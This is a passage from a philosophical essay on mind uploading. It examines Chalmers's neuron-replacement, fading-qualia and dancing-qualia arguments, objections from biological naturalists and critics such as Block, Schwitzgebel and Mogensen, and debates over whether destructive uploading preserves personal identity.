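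In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026), the philosopher Huaping Wang applies the idea to uploading. Wang finds three features of mortal computation in consciousness. Mortal computation must constantly take in energy and give off waste, and the brain's energy use falls markedly when deep anaesthesia removes consciousness. It depends on the history and structure of one particular system, just as an experience always belongs to one particular subject. It also decays, as consciousness does in degenerative disease and death. Wang grants that functionally equivalent artificial neurons are metaphysically possible but thinks the laws of nature rule them out.

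These parallels are weak evidence. As Wang notes, anaesthesia also disrupts the links between the cortex and the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, so a functionalist would expect consciousness to disappear too. Every upload's experiences would likewise belong to one particular subject, the upload itself. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" with artificial hardware in mind, so even if consciousness requires mortal computation, a machine might still be conscious. The energy argument shows at most that the brain does its work in an energy-efficient way. A digital computer that used more energy to do the same work might still have the same experiences.

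The biological naturalists also disagree about which feature of life matters. Seth relies partly on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks the emphasis on prediction is probably a mistake. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. If so, consciousness may require these properties without ruling out conscious machines.

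### A role and the thing that fills it

Block's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even to a perfect functional copy. He distinguishes a role from its realizer, the physical mechanism that fills the role. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck, and different microscopic structures fill it in a wine glass and a dry biscuit. Computations in the brain are also roles, filled by electrical and chemical processes in cells.

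In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block argues that most theories of consciousness cover only computational roles and leave out the possibility that consciousness requires the biological processes that carry out those roles. He points to a tension in how we judge other beings, since an advanced AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the roles matter most, but a worse one if the underlying processes do. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, Block admits that these processes might themselves turn out to be computational, but he thinks that at lower levels we eventually reach something that is not.

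A speaker at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference (ESPP 2026) doubts that the distinction between roles and realizers works for living things, because the two are too closely bound together. If so, a perfect functional copy in another material would be hard to conceive of, let alone build. Block raises a possibility more troubling for Chalmers, that such a copy could exist but lack experience.

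A functionalist can ask Block which process matters, and why. If two materials play exactly the same role, swapping one for the other changes nothing that a person says, remembers or notices, so it would be odd if the swap removed the person's pain. Block has not identified a realizer that consciousness needs. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two varieties and finds neither entirely compelling.

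Chalmers cannot dismiss the possibility that the material might make a difference as quickly as Dennett can, because he believes that no amount of knowledge about what a system does tells us what it feels. His third step still describes our knowledge correctly, since nobody has shown that a particular biological process is necessary. But when we know this little, suspending judgment seems at least as reasonable as assuming that both kinds of system can be conscious. The case for functionalism therefore depends heavily on the argument from neuron replacement.

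### Dennett, Kurzweil and Brown

*The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) praised the singularity article as a model of clarity but called it "a mystery story of sorts". Dennett thought its real subject was Chalmers's views on consciousness. Chalmers replied that these views, especially the further-fact view, play only a marginal role in the article.

Dennett liked Chalmers's arguments for functionalism and mainly asked why they had not led Chalmers to type-A materialism. If a silicon copy of a brain must be conscious, perhaps there is nothing more to consciousness than what the brain does. Chalmers replied that it would be strange, but not logically impossible, for a functional copy to lack experience. Even if it were impossible, he added, his arguments would show only that if either the brain or its copy is conscious, so is the other. Someone will therefore see the same gap, if any,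 between silicon and experience as between neurons and experience.

Chalmers is right as a matter of logic, because an argument that two things are alike does not explain either of them. But Dennett could argue that an upload would insist its consciousness was a further fact, and that we could explain everything it said by how its circuits work. The same kind of explanation would apply to Chalmers's own insistence, which makes it less clear how far we should trust it. Dennett also offered seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers rejects type-A materialism, including faith and fame. Chalmers called these hopeless, because many people with quite different outlooks see the same gap.

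According to Chalmers, Kurzweil also thinks that explaining what the brain does leaves experience unexplained, and that it takes a "leap of faith" to regard anyone else as conscious. Yet Kurzweil expects machines that seem conscious to be conscious. Chalmers offered this as evidence that his own combination of views is not entirely idiosyncratic. Their tests differ slightly, however, because Chalmers's arguments concern machines organised like a brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might seem conscious, and so pass Kurzweil's test, but Chalmers's arguments would not apply to it.

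Brown tried to show that a materialist could accept zombies, which in philosophy are beings physically identical to conscious people but without experience. Chalmers is well known for arguing that if zombies are possible, materialism is false, because all the physical facts could then be the same while consciousness was missing. Brown's argument assumes that consciousness is a biological process, so that even a perfect simulation of a conscious person is not conscious. If that simulation is placed in a simulated world with the same physics as ours, Brown argued, the simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original within that world but has no experience, and is therefore a zombie.

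Chalmers replied that a perfect simulation of a physical system is not a physical duplicate of it, because the original brain consists of neurons and the simulation consists of activity in silicon. A scientist inside the simulated world would find what looked like neurons, but only as an explorer on another planet might find a clear, drinkable liquid that looked like water but had a different chemistry. The simulated person is therefore a functional duplicate without consciousness, which biological materialists have always thought possible.

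Chalmers added that the biological view starts to resemble Russellian monism when applied to a simulation that reproduces even the smallest physical interactions. Russellian monism holds that physics describes only what matter does, and that consciousness depends on what matter is in itself. The simulation has a counterpart for everything cells do, including every chemical reaction and electric field, so a biological theorist who denies that it could be conscious would have to attribute the difference to the nature of the matter itself.

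## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

Chalmers thought the best way to judge whether a functional isomorph would be conscious is to imagine gradually turning a conscious person into one. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons with silicon chips, one by one, while she watches a basketball game. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the neurons around it work as before and her behavior doesn't change. If someone asks whether she is conscious, she says yes, even after all her neurons have been replaced.

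The argument has six steps:

1. We can replace the parts of a conscious person's brain one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly what the originals did.
2. Throughout the process, the person behaves just as they would have without it, and goes on saying that they are conscious.
3. Their consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade away, or remain complete to the end.
4. It is very unlikely to disappear suddenly.
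5. It is very unlikely to fade away.
6. So it very probably remains complete to the end, and the resulting upload is conscious.

Chalmers first assumes that functional isomorphs are possible. It follows that replacing the neurons would not change behaviour, because a brain whose parts all do the same things sends the same signals to the mouth and hands. Most of the debate is about the possibilities that consciousness would suddenly disappear or fade.

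The 2010 article covers all this in a few pages and refers readers to a much fuller version, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995). Philosophers use "qualia" to mean the felt qualities of experience, such as the ache of a headache. Searle and others had already discussed neuron replacement, and Chalmers's contribution was to look closely at the people partway through the process.

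### Sudden loss, fading or no change

In a footnote to the 2010 article, Chalmers supposed that we could measure how complex a conscious state is, for example by counting the bits of information in a person's visual experience. The measure is high for an ordinary waking person and zero for an unconscious system. If the measure is zero at the end of the process, it must either pass through the values in between or skip them. The woman's experience of the game might contain 1,000 bits, a number kept small for illustration.

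| Share of brain replaced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience stays | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Experience fades | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Experience disappears suddenly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Consciousness might not fade so evenly. The fading might also stop early and leave the upload with 300 bits, but the upload would then be permanently in the position of someone partway through a fade.

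Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that consciousness has a quantity as well as a quality. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, explains that Bostrom meant quantity in the sense that there is more pain when two people have headaches than when one does. A half-replaced brain might then have less of the same experience. Chalmers answered in another footnote by asking what happens to the bits. If they fall along with the quantity, experience fades. If they stay at 1,000 until the quantity runs out, experience disappears suddenly. Bostrom may be right, but his suggestion does not add another outcome to the table.

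### Could one neuron make the difference?

In the bottom row of the table, experience vanishes as the replaced share rises from 40 to 60 per cent, a step of about 17 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The surgeons could replace these neurons in ten smaller batches instead. Either the bits fall gradually from batch to batch, which is fading, or they all vanish with one batch. If they all vanish with one batch, we can divide that batch into ten and repeat the test. After ten rounds a batch contains about two neurons, and after eleven it contains less than one. So unless experience fades, replacing a single neuron or a piece of one makes the difference between a vivid experience of a basketball game and no experience.

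Chalmers found this incredible because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and because any particular place for it would be arbitrary. He added in 2010 that if partial uploading became common, some people would be one tiny replacement away from losing all experience, with no change in their behaviour. He also imagined swapping the crucial neuron and its chip back and forth, so that a whole field of experience blinked on and off. The blinking is not so strange in itself because, as Mogensen points out, some researchers think that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames, and nobody would be conscious during the gaps to notice them.

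A small change can sometimes have a large effect, as when one more book brings down a shelf. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue on these grounds that philosophers should be careful about assuming that abrupt changes need abrupt causes. In the model that Mogensen reports from their article, H is the vividness of a person's experience and L depends on the number of active neurons in the brain. H changes over time according to

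dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. One stable value is H = √((1 + √(1 + 4L))/2), which is 1 when L is 0 and about 0.71 when L is −0.25. Below −0.25 this value no longer exists, and H falls to zero. Losing one more neuron can therefore end an experience that was still fairly vivid, even though the underlying law is continuous.

Mogensen replies that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows such an equation. He also observes that H passes, however quickly, through the values in between on its way to zero. The example includes some ordinary fading too, since vividness drops by more than a quarter before the collapse. Another difficulty is that a shelf's parts move when it collapses, but in neuron replacement every part of the brain goes on doing what it did before. Vividness would therefore have to collapse without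 affecting anything the brain does.

Mogensen has his own defence of sudden disappearance. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard each time until the pencil leaves no mark, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow for as long as there is a sentence to read. Similarly, the brain activity that carries an experience might gradually degrade as chips replace neurons, while the scene the person experiences stays vivid until nothing is left to carry it. The sudden loss is then less mysterious because it follows a gradual change. But faint writing is harder to read, whereas the chips work as well as the neurons did, so we would have to believe that the activity is degrading even though it has all its usual effects.

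### The man who insists that nothing has changed

The more natural suggestion is that consciousness fades gradually. Chalmers imagined someone halfway through this fading, whom he called Joe. At the basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only pale pink and murky brown. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. In the 2010 version, someone like Joe might have lost his visual experience altogether while keeping his hearing, or might experience the world in black and white.

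Joe sincerely believes what he says. He is rational and attentive, but he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. Chalmers thought it much more plausible that a rational, attentive conscious being can tell roughly what its experience is like. Experience fades in ordinary life, as when we fall asleep, but a drowsy person does not usually think they are wide awake. Dogs experience fewer colours than we do, but they also tell fewer colours apart, whereas Joe distinguishes as many shades of red as before.

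Searle described a more frightening possibility, in which you realise that you are going blind as the chips go in. You try to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly say, "I see a red object." You are right about going blind, but you have lost control of your body. Chalmers replied that nothing in your brain could amount to this belief or to horror at going blind. Your remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done if you could see normally, and the chips are doing what the other neurons would have done. This seems right unless beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in the brain.

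Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see, so people can be this wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answered that these patients have impaired reasoning, while Joe's mind works as well as anyone's. Block, in a 2023 book that Mogensen discusses, objects that something is obviously wrong with Joe, because his introspection gives him false answers. If Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his brain has the same organisation as a healthy one, he assumes that organisation is all that matters, which is what he set out to show. Mogensen accepts the objection but suspects that someone will find an answer to it, since Joe's case is so bizarre.

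Chalmers allows that many small losses of consciousness could add up to a large one, but he rejects fading because of what it would imply about Joe. His argument is easy to mistake for a slippery slope. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, presents it as an induction in which replacing one neuron makes no difference to consciousness, so replacing them all one by one makes no difference either. The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

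### Dancing qualia

Even if an upload must have some experience, that experience might differ from the original's. The woman's upload might see blue where she saw red, or taste fish when it ate chocolate, and still behave as she would. The story of Joe does not rule this out. Someone halfway from red to blue might see purple, but he could still distinguish as many shades as before, and they could be just as vivid, so he would not be wrong in the way that Joe is.

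Chalmers therefore devised a separate thought experiment. Suppose the woman sees an apple as red and her silicon isomorph sees it as blue. Chalmers compares the experiences of people with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the brain replaced. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one neighbouring pair must have experiences that a single person could tell apart. Say the person with 30 per cent silicon sees red and the person with 40 per cent sees blue.

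Surgeons now give the person whose brain is 30 per cent silicon a spare silicon circuit. It does the same job as the tenth of the brain that is still made of neurons in this person but is silicon in the other. They also install a switch that transfers control from those neurons to the circuit. When someone flips the switch, the person's experience of the apple changes from red to blue. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person does not gasp, comment or even lose the thread of the conversation. If the switch is flipped back and forth, the colours dance between red and blue, and the person still notices nothing.

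Chalmers originally thought this more absurd than anything that happens to Joe, because the change is sudden and happens in full view. He also thought it would give us reason to doubt our own experience, because the molecules in our brains are always being replaced. If the material matters as well as the organisation, our experiences of colour might be switching back and forth now. A biological theorist could answer that replacing a molecule inside a living cell is a much smaller change than replacing the cell with a chip. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to regard the fading argument as the stronger one.

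Chalmers chose a tenth of the brain because replacing as much as half at once might create a new person, who could hardly be expected to notice how their experience differed from the original person's. The experiment does not rule out that an upload would see a slightly darker red than the original, if the change can be divided into ten steps too small for anyone to notice. It also does not directly cover an upload that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, because the spare circuit has to run at the same speed as the neurons around it. Chalmers answered that we can run the experiment on a slowed-down version of the upload, and that it would be odd if speed alone turned red into blue. That seems reasonable, but his own reason for uploading was to keep up with much faster machines, so a cautious person might want to try the slow version first.

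### From neurons to simulations

If an isomorph must be conscious and have the same kind of experience as the original, then consciousness is an organizational invariant. As Chalmers states the principle, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. The grain is fine enough when it determines everything the system is disposed to do. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because twins with the same brain organisation have different experiences if one is asleep and the other awake.

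A good enough computer simulation of a brain shares its causal organisation, so the principle implies that the simulation shares its experiences. Chalmers therefore classes a simulated mind with the simulated computer rather than the simulated rainstorm. Nobody can find anything that would be lost if we replaced neurons with chips that do the same work, whereas the pavement would gradually dry out if we replaced the drops in a storm one by one with numbers in a computer.

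The principle does not imply that anyone can build such a simulation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, mentions a reason to doubt that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being is possible. In air like ours, it would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. Chalmers can accept this, because his principle applies only to systems that have the same organisation.

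The principle also covers some odd systems. Instead of chips, we could replace the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, which would give us something like Block's nation of China. We could then merge their jobs until a single clerk does all the work and keeps records on paper. Chalmers accepts that the whole system would have experiences, though the clerk would not be the one having them. Many people will find this harder to believe than anything about Joe. They can argue in reverse that the clerk's system has no experiences, so experience must have disappeared at some point during the changes.

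*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) offers functionalists a stricter rule about which systems count as conscious. A system must be able to respond differently if its inputs change, and this ability must belong to parts that contribute to its operation, not to idle machinery attached to it. Under this rule, a film of someone's brain activity would not be conscious, because no frame causes the next. The clerk is harder to exclude, since changing a record would change what the clerk writes next.

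### Whether Joe's word counts for anything

Chalmers's case against fading depends on the claim that rational, conscious beings are not wildly wrong about their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that human introspection is highly unreliable, even about current experience. For example, some people say they experience a wide, detailed visual scene, sounds and the feeling of their shoes all at once, while others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a real disagreement about what experience is like, and that at least one side is badly mistaken. If ordinary people can be so wrong about their experience, perhaps Joe can be too.

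These mistakes are milder than Joe's, however. People may overlook the feeling of their shoes, but they notice it when someone mentions it. Joe would never discover that his reds are pink, however many colour charts we showed him.

Schwitzgebel's main objection would apply even if human introspection were excellent. He and the philosopher David Billy Udell first developed it against the Chip Test, which Susan Schneider proposed to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. In the test, surgeons replace part of a person's brain with a chip, and the person checks whether any experience is missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel pointed out that a chip designed to do the work of neurons will also send the signals that the person's report depends on. The person will report no loss whether or not there is one, so the report is worthless as evidence to anyone who already doubted that silicon can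 support consciousness.

To apply this to Joe, Schwitzgebel imagines that one part of the brain handles introspection by sending queries to the others. It queries the visual area about whether any red experience is going on. If the visual area now consists of chips, it sends back the same signal that the neurons would have sent. Joe's mistake is no more surprising than that of someone with perfect eyesight who looks at a red tree through a device that turns red light green. Real brains are surely less tidy, as Schwitzgebel says, but on any realistic account, introspection would also rely on signals that the chips preserve.

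He adds that Chalmers is addressing people who are undecided about whether an all-silicon person is conscious. If they could take such a person's word for it, they would not need an argument. Nor should they trust someone with one remaining neuron. They do trust someone with no chips, and presumably someone with one chip. But Joe is in between, and they have no obvious reason to extend their trust to him rather than their distrust.

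Chalmers could reply that if fading occurs, Joe is conscious and the all-silicon person is not, and everything we know about conscious beings suggests that they have a fair idea of what they are experiencing. This reply has some force, but all the conscious beings we know about have brains made entirely of living cells. We have no experience of how well people with mixed brains know their own minds, and if material does affect experience, their brains are where we should expect introspection to fail.

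A better defence does not rely on Joe's accuracy. A reader's comment on *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, a forum page about an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, points out that a brain and its simulation would hold the same beliefs about their experience, because introspection responds only to causal organisation and they share the same organisation. If the brain were conscious and the simulation were not, the brain's belief that it is conscious would be true only by a surprising coincidence, since the same process would have produced that belief in a zombie.

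A biological theorist can reply that it isn't luck when people correctly judge that they are conscious. A vending machine that cannot detect perfect counterfeits is still reliable in a town where nobody makes them. Human introspection developed in a world without silicon brains, so it may likewise work well here without being able to tell neurons from chips. This reply keeps the biological theory consistent, but it makes my confidence that I am conscious depend on my confidence that my head contains no chips, which many people will find hard to accept.

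Schwitzgebel does not reject Chalmers's conclusion. He grants that treating everyone in the series as conscious is in some ways more elegant, but he has a different reason for thinking that consciousness does not require our biology. The universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, and we would be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material.

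### Neither conscious nor unconscious

Mogensen proposes an outcome that is missing from the table. The woman at the game begins with a vivid experience. As the chips go in, it becomes indeterminate whether she still has it, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. She definitely never has any other experience, such as a paler or quieter one, and by the end she definitely has no experience at all. She is never like Joe, who is definitely conscious and badly mistaken, and no single chip takes her from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious.

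He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually turn into gold without altering its shape. Halfway through, the question of whether the statue is a bronze has no answer, but it is never a bronze of Plato. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain. The chips preserve the pattern, but it becomes unclear whether the activity is still *brain* activity. In terms of the table, the experience always has 1,000 bits or none, but the degree to which it is true that she has it declines.

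This works well if the surgeons choose neurons at random, but they might replace all the visual neurons before any others. The woman would then seem to be definitely conscious of the noise and definitely not conscious of the players, while insisting that she could see them. To avoid this, Mogensen needs holism, the view that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of one overall experience. On that view, if the chips make it unclear whether she has the overall experience, they also make it unclear whether she has any part of it.

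Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats. Critics often reject it because they think activity in the visual areas is enough for visual experience, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. Even healthy people could then have experiences they can't report, which undermines the claim that rational people know what they are experiencing. So, as Mogensen says, Chalmers's argument is in some difficulty whether or not holism is true, though Mogensen allows that the difficulty may be avoidable.

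The main problem with the proposal is that it may be neither true nor false that someone is in pain. Chalmers and many other philosophers have the intuition that consciousness cannot have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that human beings evolved gradually from single cells, so if cells are not conscious, there were probably borderline creatures along the way. This is a fair point, but those creatures presumably had simple minds, and it is harder to accept that someone who is arguing with the referee and explaining the rules to a neighbour might be a borderline case. The proposal gives biological theorists a consistent answer to Chalmers, but no new reason to think they are right.

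### How strong the conclusion is

Chalmers did not regard the argument as a proof. He called it "by far the most plausible hypothesis" that full consciousness remains throughout, but accepted that it is logically possible for replacement to turn everyone into zombies. The ideas of Joe and of dancing colours contain no contradiction. He wrote in 1995 that the thought experiments show what anyone who rejects the principle has to accept, and that any theory of consciousness has to deal with them.

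Chalmers's "by far" now looks too confident. He showed that a biological theorist has to accept something strange, but Mogensen's borderline cases are less strange than Joe. Schwitzgebel's account of the chips also makes Joe less strange than he first appears. Functionalism still gives the simplest description of the series, because it treats everyone in it alike. For someone with no prior commitment, this makes it more likely than not that a functional isomorph would be conscious. It probably should not persuade someone who already has good reasons to think consciousness requires living cells.

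Chalmers also thought it very likely that partial uploading would convince most people that uploading preserves consciousness. He expected that once people had friends and relatives who behaved normally with a few artificial circuits in their heads, few would seriously think these people felt nothing, and full uploads would gradually come to seem conscious too. Calling uploads zombies would then seem like calling people of another ethnicity or gender zombies.

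The prediction is plausible, since it is hard to live with someone who laughs at your jokes and doubt that they are conscious. But the comparison works only if the difference between neurons and silicon is as irrelevant to consciousness as ethnicity or gender. Biological theorists have a reason to doubt that uploads are conscious, because uploads lack a living brain. That reason doesn't apply to people of different ethnicities or genders, who all have the same kind of living brain.

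Widespread acceptance of uploads as conscious would not be evidence that they are. Suppose you think uploads are equally likely to be conscious or to be zombies. They behave the same way in both cases, so the chance that their families will be convinced they are conscious is also the same, say 95 per cent. When you learn that the families are convinced, the probability that uploads are conscious is (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95), which is still 0.5.

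The same applies to someone who volunteers for the switch experiment. Chalmers wrote that running it would be pointless, because he already knew that he would report a constant shade of red. He added that he would come away more convinced than ever, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But if he would give the same report whether or not the colour had changed, his report should not persuade anyone else.

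## The argument that destructive uploading is death

Even if Chalmers is right that a functional copy of a woman's brain would be conscious and would see the same red when it looked at an apple, destructive uploading might still kill her. Two people can share the same functional organization without being the same person, since Chalmers would be dead if someone killed him and spared his imaginary functional twin. Personal identity is therefore not an organizational invariant, even if consciousness is, so no argument that chips can support the same consciousness as neurons can show that an upload is the person whose brain it copies.

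The twin case shows that the same organisation alone is not enough for survival, but organisation that a person passes on in the right way might be enough. The twin merely happens to match Chalmers, while an upload has the original's memories because the original had them. Most philosophers think that a person's earlier states have to help cause the later ones, and nothing in Chalmers's mind caused anything in the twin's.

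Chalmers distinguishes the *optimistic view*, on which an upload is the same person as the original, from the *pessimistic view*, on which it is not. If the original brain goes on living, the person survives on either view. If the procedure destroys the brain, optimists think the person has survived, while pessimists think the procedure has killed the person and created "a sort of digital twin".

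The same disagreement arises over Parfit's teletransportation, and Chalmers thinks the two cases raise closely related issues if uploads are conscious. In *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Mark Walker adopts an "equivalency thesis", which holds that if people can survive a move from one carbon body to another, they can also survive a move from carbon to silicon. This lets him apply decades of argument about teletransportation to uploading.

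### What survival might require

One extreme view, which Chalmers suspects nobody holds, is that a person survives only as long as their brain keeps exactly the same matter, so nobody survives the loss of a single molecule. At the other extreme is the view that anyone with the same conscious states as you is you, so you would have no selfish reason to mind dying if you had a perfect twin. Most theorists think survival requires some sort of continuity, but they disagree about which sort.

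On *biological* theories, a person survives only if the brain or the living organism survives intact. *Psychological* theories require the right sort of mental continuity, in which memories last and earlier mental states cause later ones. On *closest-continuer* theories, a person survives as the most closely related later being, if that being meets certain conditions.

| Theory | If the brain is gone | If the brain lives on |
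|---|---|---|
| Biological | The person is dead | The person is the one with the brain |
| Psychological | The person survives, if the upload is conscious | Both have a claim to be the person |
| Closest-continuer | The person survives as the upload | The person is the one with the brain |

Chalmers does not separately treat the theory that each person has a nonphysical self. Someone who believes in such selves still has to say when they persist, and might think that a self stays with the brain or that it goes with the person's memories.

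Walker tries to weaken the biological theory with a story about aliens. They tell you that within twelve hours a massive stroke will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of you survives. Most of the people Walker asked would rather the replica survived. Someone might choose the replica to spare their family, so Walker stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and that you would rather live with the damage than die. He concludes that you would prefer the replica to survive only if you expected to survive as the replica.

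But people cannot put aside their other concerns just because they are told to, and those who chose the replica may still have been thinking of their children or their work. A biological theorist will say that a truly selfish person who understood the choice would keep the damaged body.

In another of Walker's stories, humanity learns that aliens have been secretly replacing everyone's body with a replica every night to protect us from radiation. Few people would conclude that they had come into existence that morning. Walker suggests that people refuse to enter Parfit's machine because they fear the unknown, not because they think they are their bodies. However, the replicas would feel sure of their past whether or not they were the people who went to bed, so their confidence is not evidence that they are the same people.

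Walker also argues that if courts treated every replica as a new person, a murderer who believed in the psychological theory could kill a rival, step into the machine and come out legally innocent. This is a good reason for courts to hold replicas responsible for what the originals did. But courts could do so without deciding whether a replica is the same person as the original, much as a company that takes over another may have to pay the other's debts.

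### What philosophers think

In 2009, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 931 professional philosophers. Chalmers reports that 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent towards a biological view. Another 12 per cent favoured a further-fact view, on which facts about bodies and minds do not settle a person's identity. The survey asked about teletransportation with new matter but did not mention uploading. Overall, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death, and the answers depended heavily on the respondent's view of identity.

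| View of identity | Teletransportation is survival | Teletransportation is death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 33% | 47% |

The 2020 survey included a question about uploading, described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation. Of the respondents, 27 per cent leaned towards survival and 54 per cent towards death. For teletransportation, the figures were 35 and 40 per cent. Doubts about consciousness probably explain part of the difference, since someone who thinks an emulation feels nothing has a reason to answer "death" that does not apply to Parfit's traveller. The 54 per cent therefore includes people who reject uploading for different reasons, and we can't tell how many would still do so if they were sure the upload would be conscious.

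### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers's argument for the pessimistic view starts with nondestructive uploading, which leaves the original person unharmed. In his example, a scanner read Dave's brain yesterday, and a computer is now running the upload. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain and body, and DigiDave, the upload. Both remember Dave's childhood and think of Dave's house as home. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it seems natural that BioDave should keep the house and the friends. The obvious explanation is that only BioDave is Dave.

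If the scanner had destroyed the brain while reading it, the computer would still have received the same information, and DigiDave would have woken with the same memories. If he was not Dave when the original brain survived, it is hard to see why destroying that brain would make him Dave.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
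3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Parfit told a similar story, which Walker quotes. A regular user of the teletransporter to Mars presses the button, but stays awake and walks out of the cubicle to complain. The attendant explains that the new scanner no longer destroys the traveller's body. If the attendant then offered to destroy it by hand, few travellers would accept on the grounds that they were already safe on Mars. Those who would refuse may wonder why they trusted the old scanner, which also destroyed the body.

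A closest-continuer theorist can reject the second premise. While BioDave exists, he is Dave's closest continuer, but if the scanner destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest that remains. On this view, survival depends on something outside the person. Suppose DigiDave wakes in a computer in Sydney. Whether he is Dave depends on whether a brain is still alive in a hospital in London, though this makes no difference to anything DigiDave thinks, feels or remembers. Chalmers remarks that some people will find this dependence unacceptable.

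The theory also has trouble with ties. If the brain is gone and a thousand computers start identical uploads at the same moment, none is closer to Dave than the rest. Walker compares picking one by lottery to holding a lottery among all the printed copies of *Hamlet* to decide which is the real play. If a tie means that nobody is Dave, starting two uploads instead of one would kill him.

Another reply rejects the first premise and holds that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. BioDave has at least as good a claim, so presumably he is Dave too. But if both are the same person as Dave, they are the same person as each other, even though they now have different bodies and thoughts. If BioDave then died, a single person would be both dead and alive.

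### Surviving as two people

The optimist can instead compare uploading to fission. Suppose surgeons put the two hemispheres of a patient's brain into different bodies, and both hemispheres work well and keep much of the patient's character. The two resulting people have equal claims to be the patient, but they cannot both be the patient, for the same reason that BioDave and DigiDave cannot both be Dave. Yet it seems wrong to say that the patient has died. If only one hemisphere had survived, we would probably say that the patient had lived, and it would be odd if saving the other one as well killed the patient.

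Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than identity. R consists of psychological connections and continuity, and one person can have it to two later people. If uploading is a kind of fission, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, although he is not identical to either.

Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, and the problems with the alternatives suggest why. It avoids the contradiction because it does not require BioDave and DigiDave to be one person. It also makes the closest-continuer theory easier to accept. Whether DigiDave counts as Dave may still depend on whether BioDave is alive, but Dave's relation to DigiDave is the same in both cases, and this relation is what Dave had reason to care about. In the symposium reply, Chalmers considered someone uploaded to two places at once and suggested that they would have a sort of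 survival that falls short of identity but gives us much of what we care about in identity. He added that splitting a brain already raises any difficulty that uploading raises here.

The reply raises what Chalmers calls uncomfortable questions about rights. If Dave survives equally as BioDave and DigiDave, they seem to have equal claims to the house. This problem looks manageable, because a court could award the house to BioDave to stop people from multiplying their claims by copying themselves, without deciding that DigiDave was a lesser continuation of Dave.

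A more serious difficulty for the fission reply is that the two cases differ. Each person who results from the hemisphere operation has half of the original brain, whereas after the scan BioDave has all of it and DigiDave has none. A biological theorist can therefore consistently say that the patient survives as two people and that Dave survives only as BioDave. The reply works only for those who already believe that psychological continuity is enough, whatever carries it. They can use it to answer the argument consistently, but it gives a pessimist no reason to agree with them.

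Even people who like the psychological theory may find its consequences hard to accept. Suppose a doctor offers BioDave a painless death an hour after the scan. On Parfit's view, this would be little worse than forgetting the past hour, since DigiDave has everything else. Most people in his position would surely refuse, though perhaps only because they are used to a world without uploads.

Michael Cerullo wanted to keep more of our ordinary idea of survival than Parfit did. In *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), he proposed that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, even in several selves at once. On his theory, Dave's consciousness continues in both BioDave and DigiDave after nondestructive uploading, so destroying the brain would end one branch and leave the other. William Bauer opposed the theory in *Against Branching Identity* (2017). If "identity" in a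 theory of this kind means being one and the same thing, the contradiction about BioDave and DigiDave returns. If it means something weaker, the theory is hard to distinguish from Parfit's.

### Whose judgement counts

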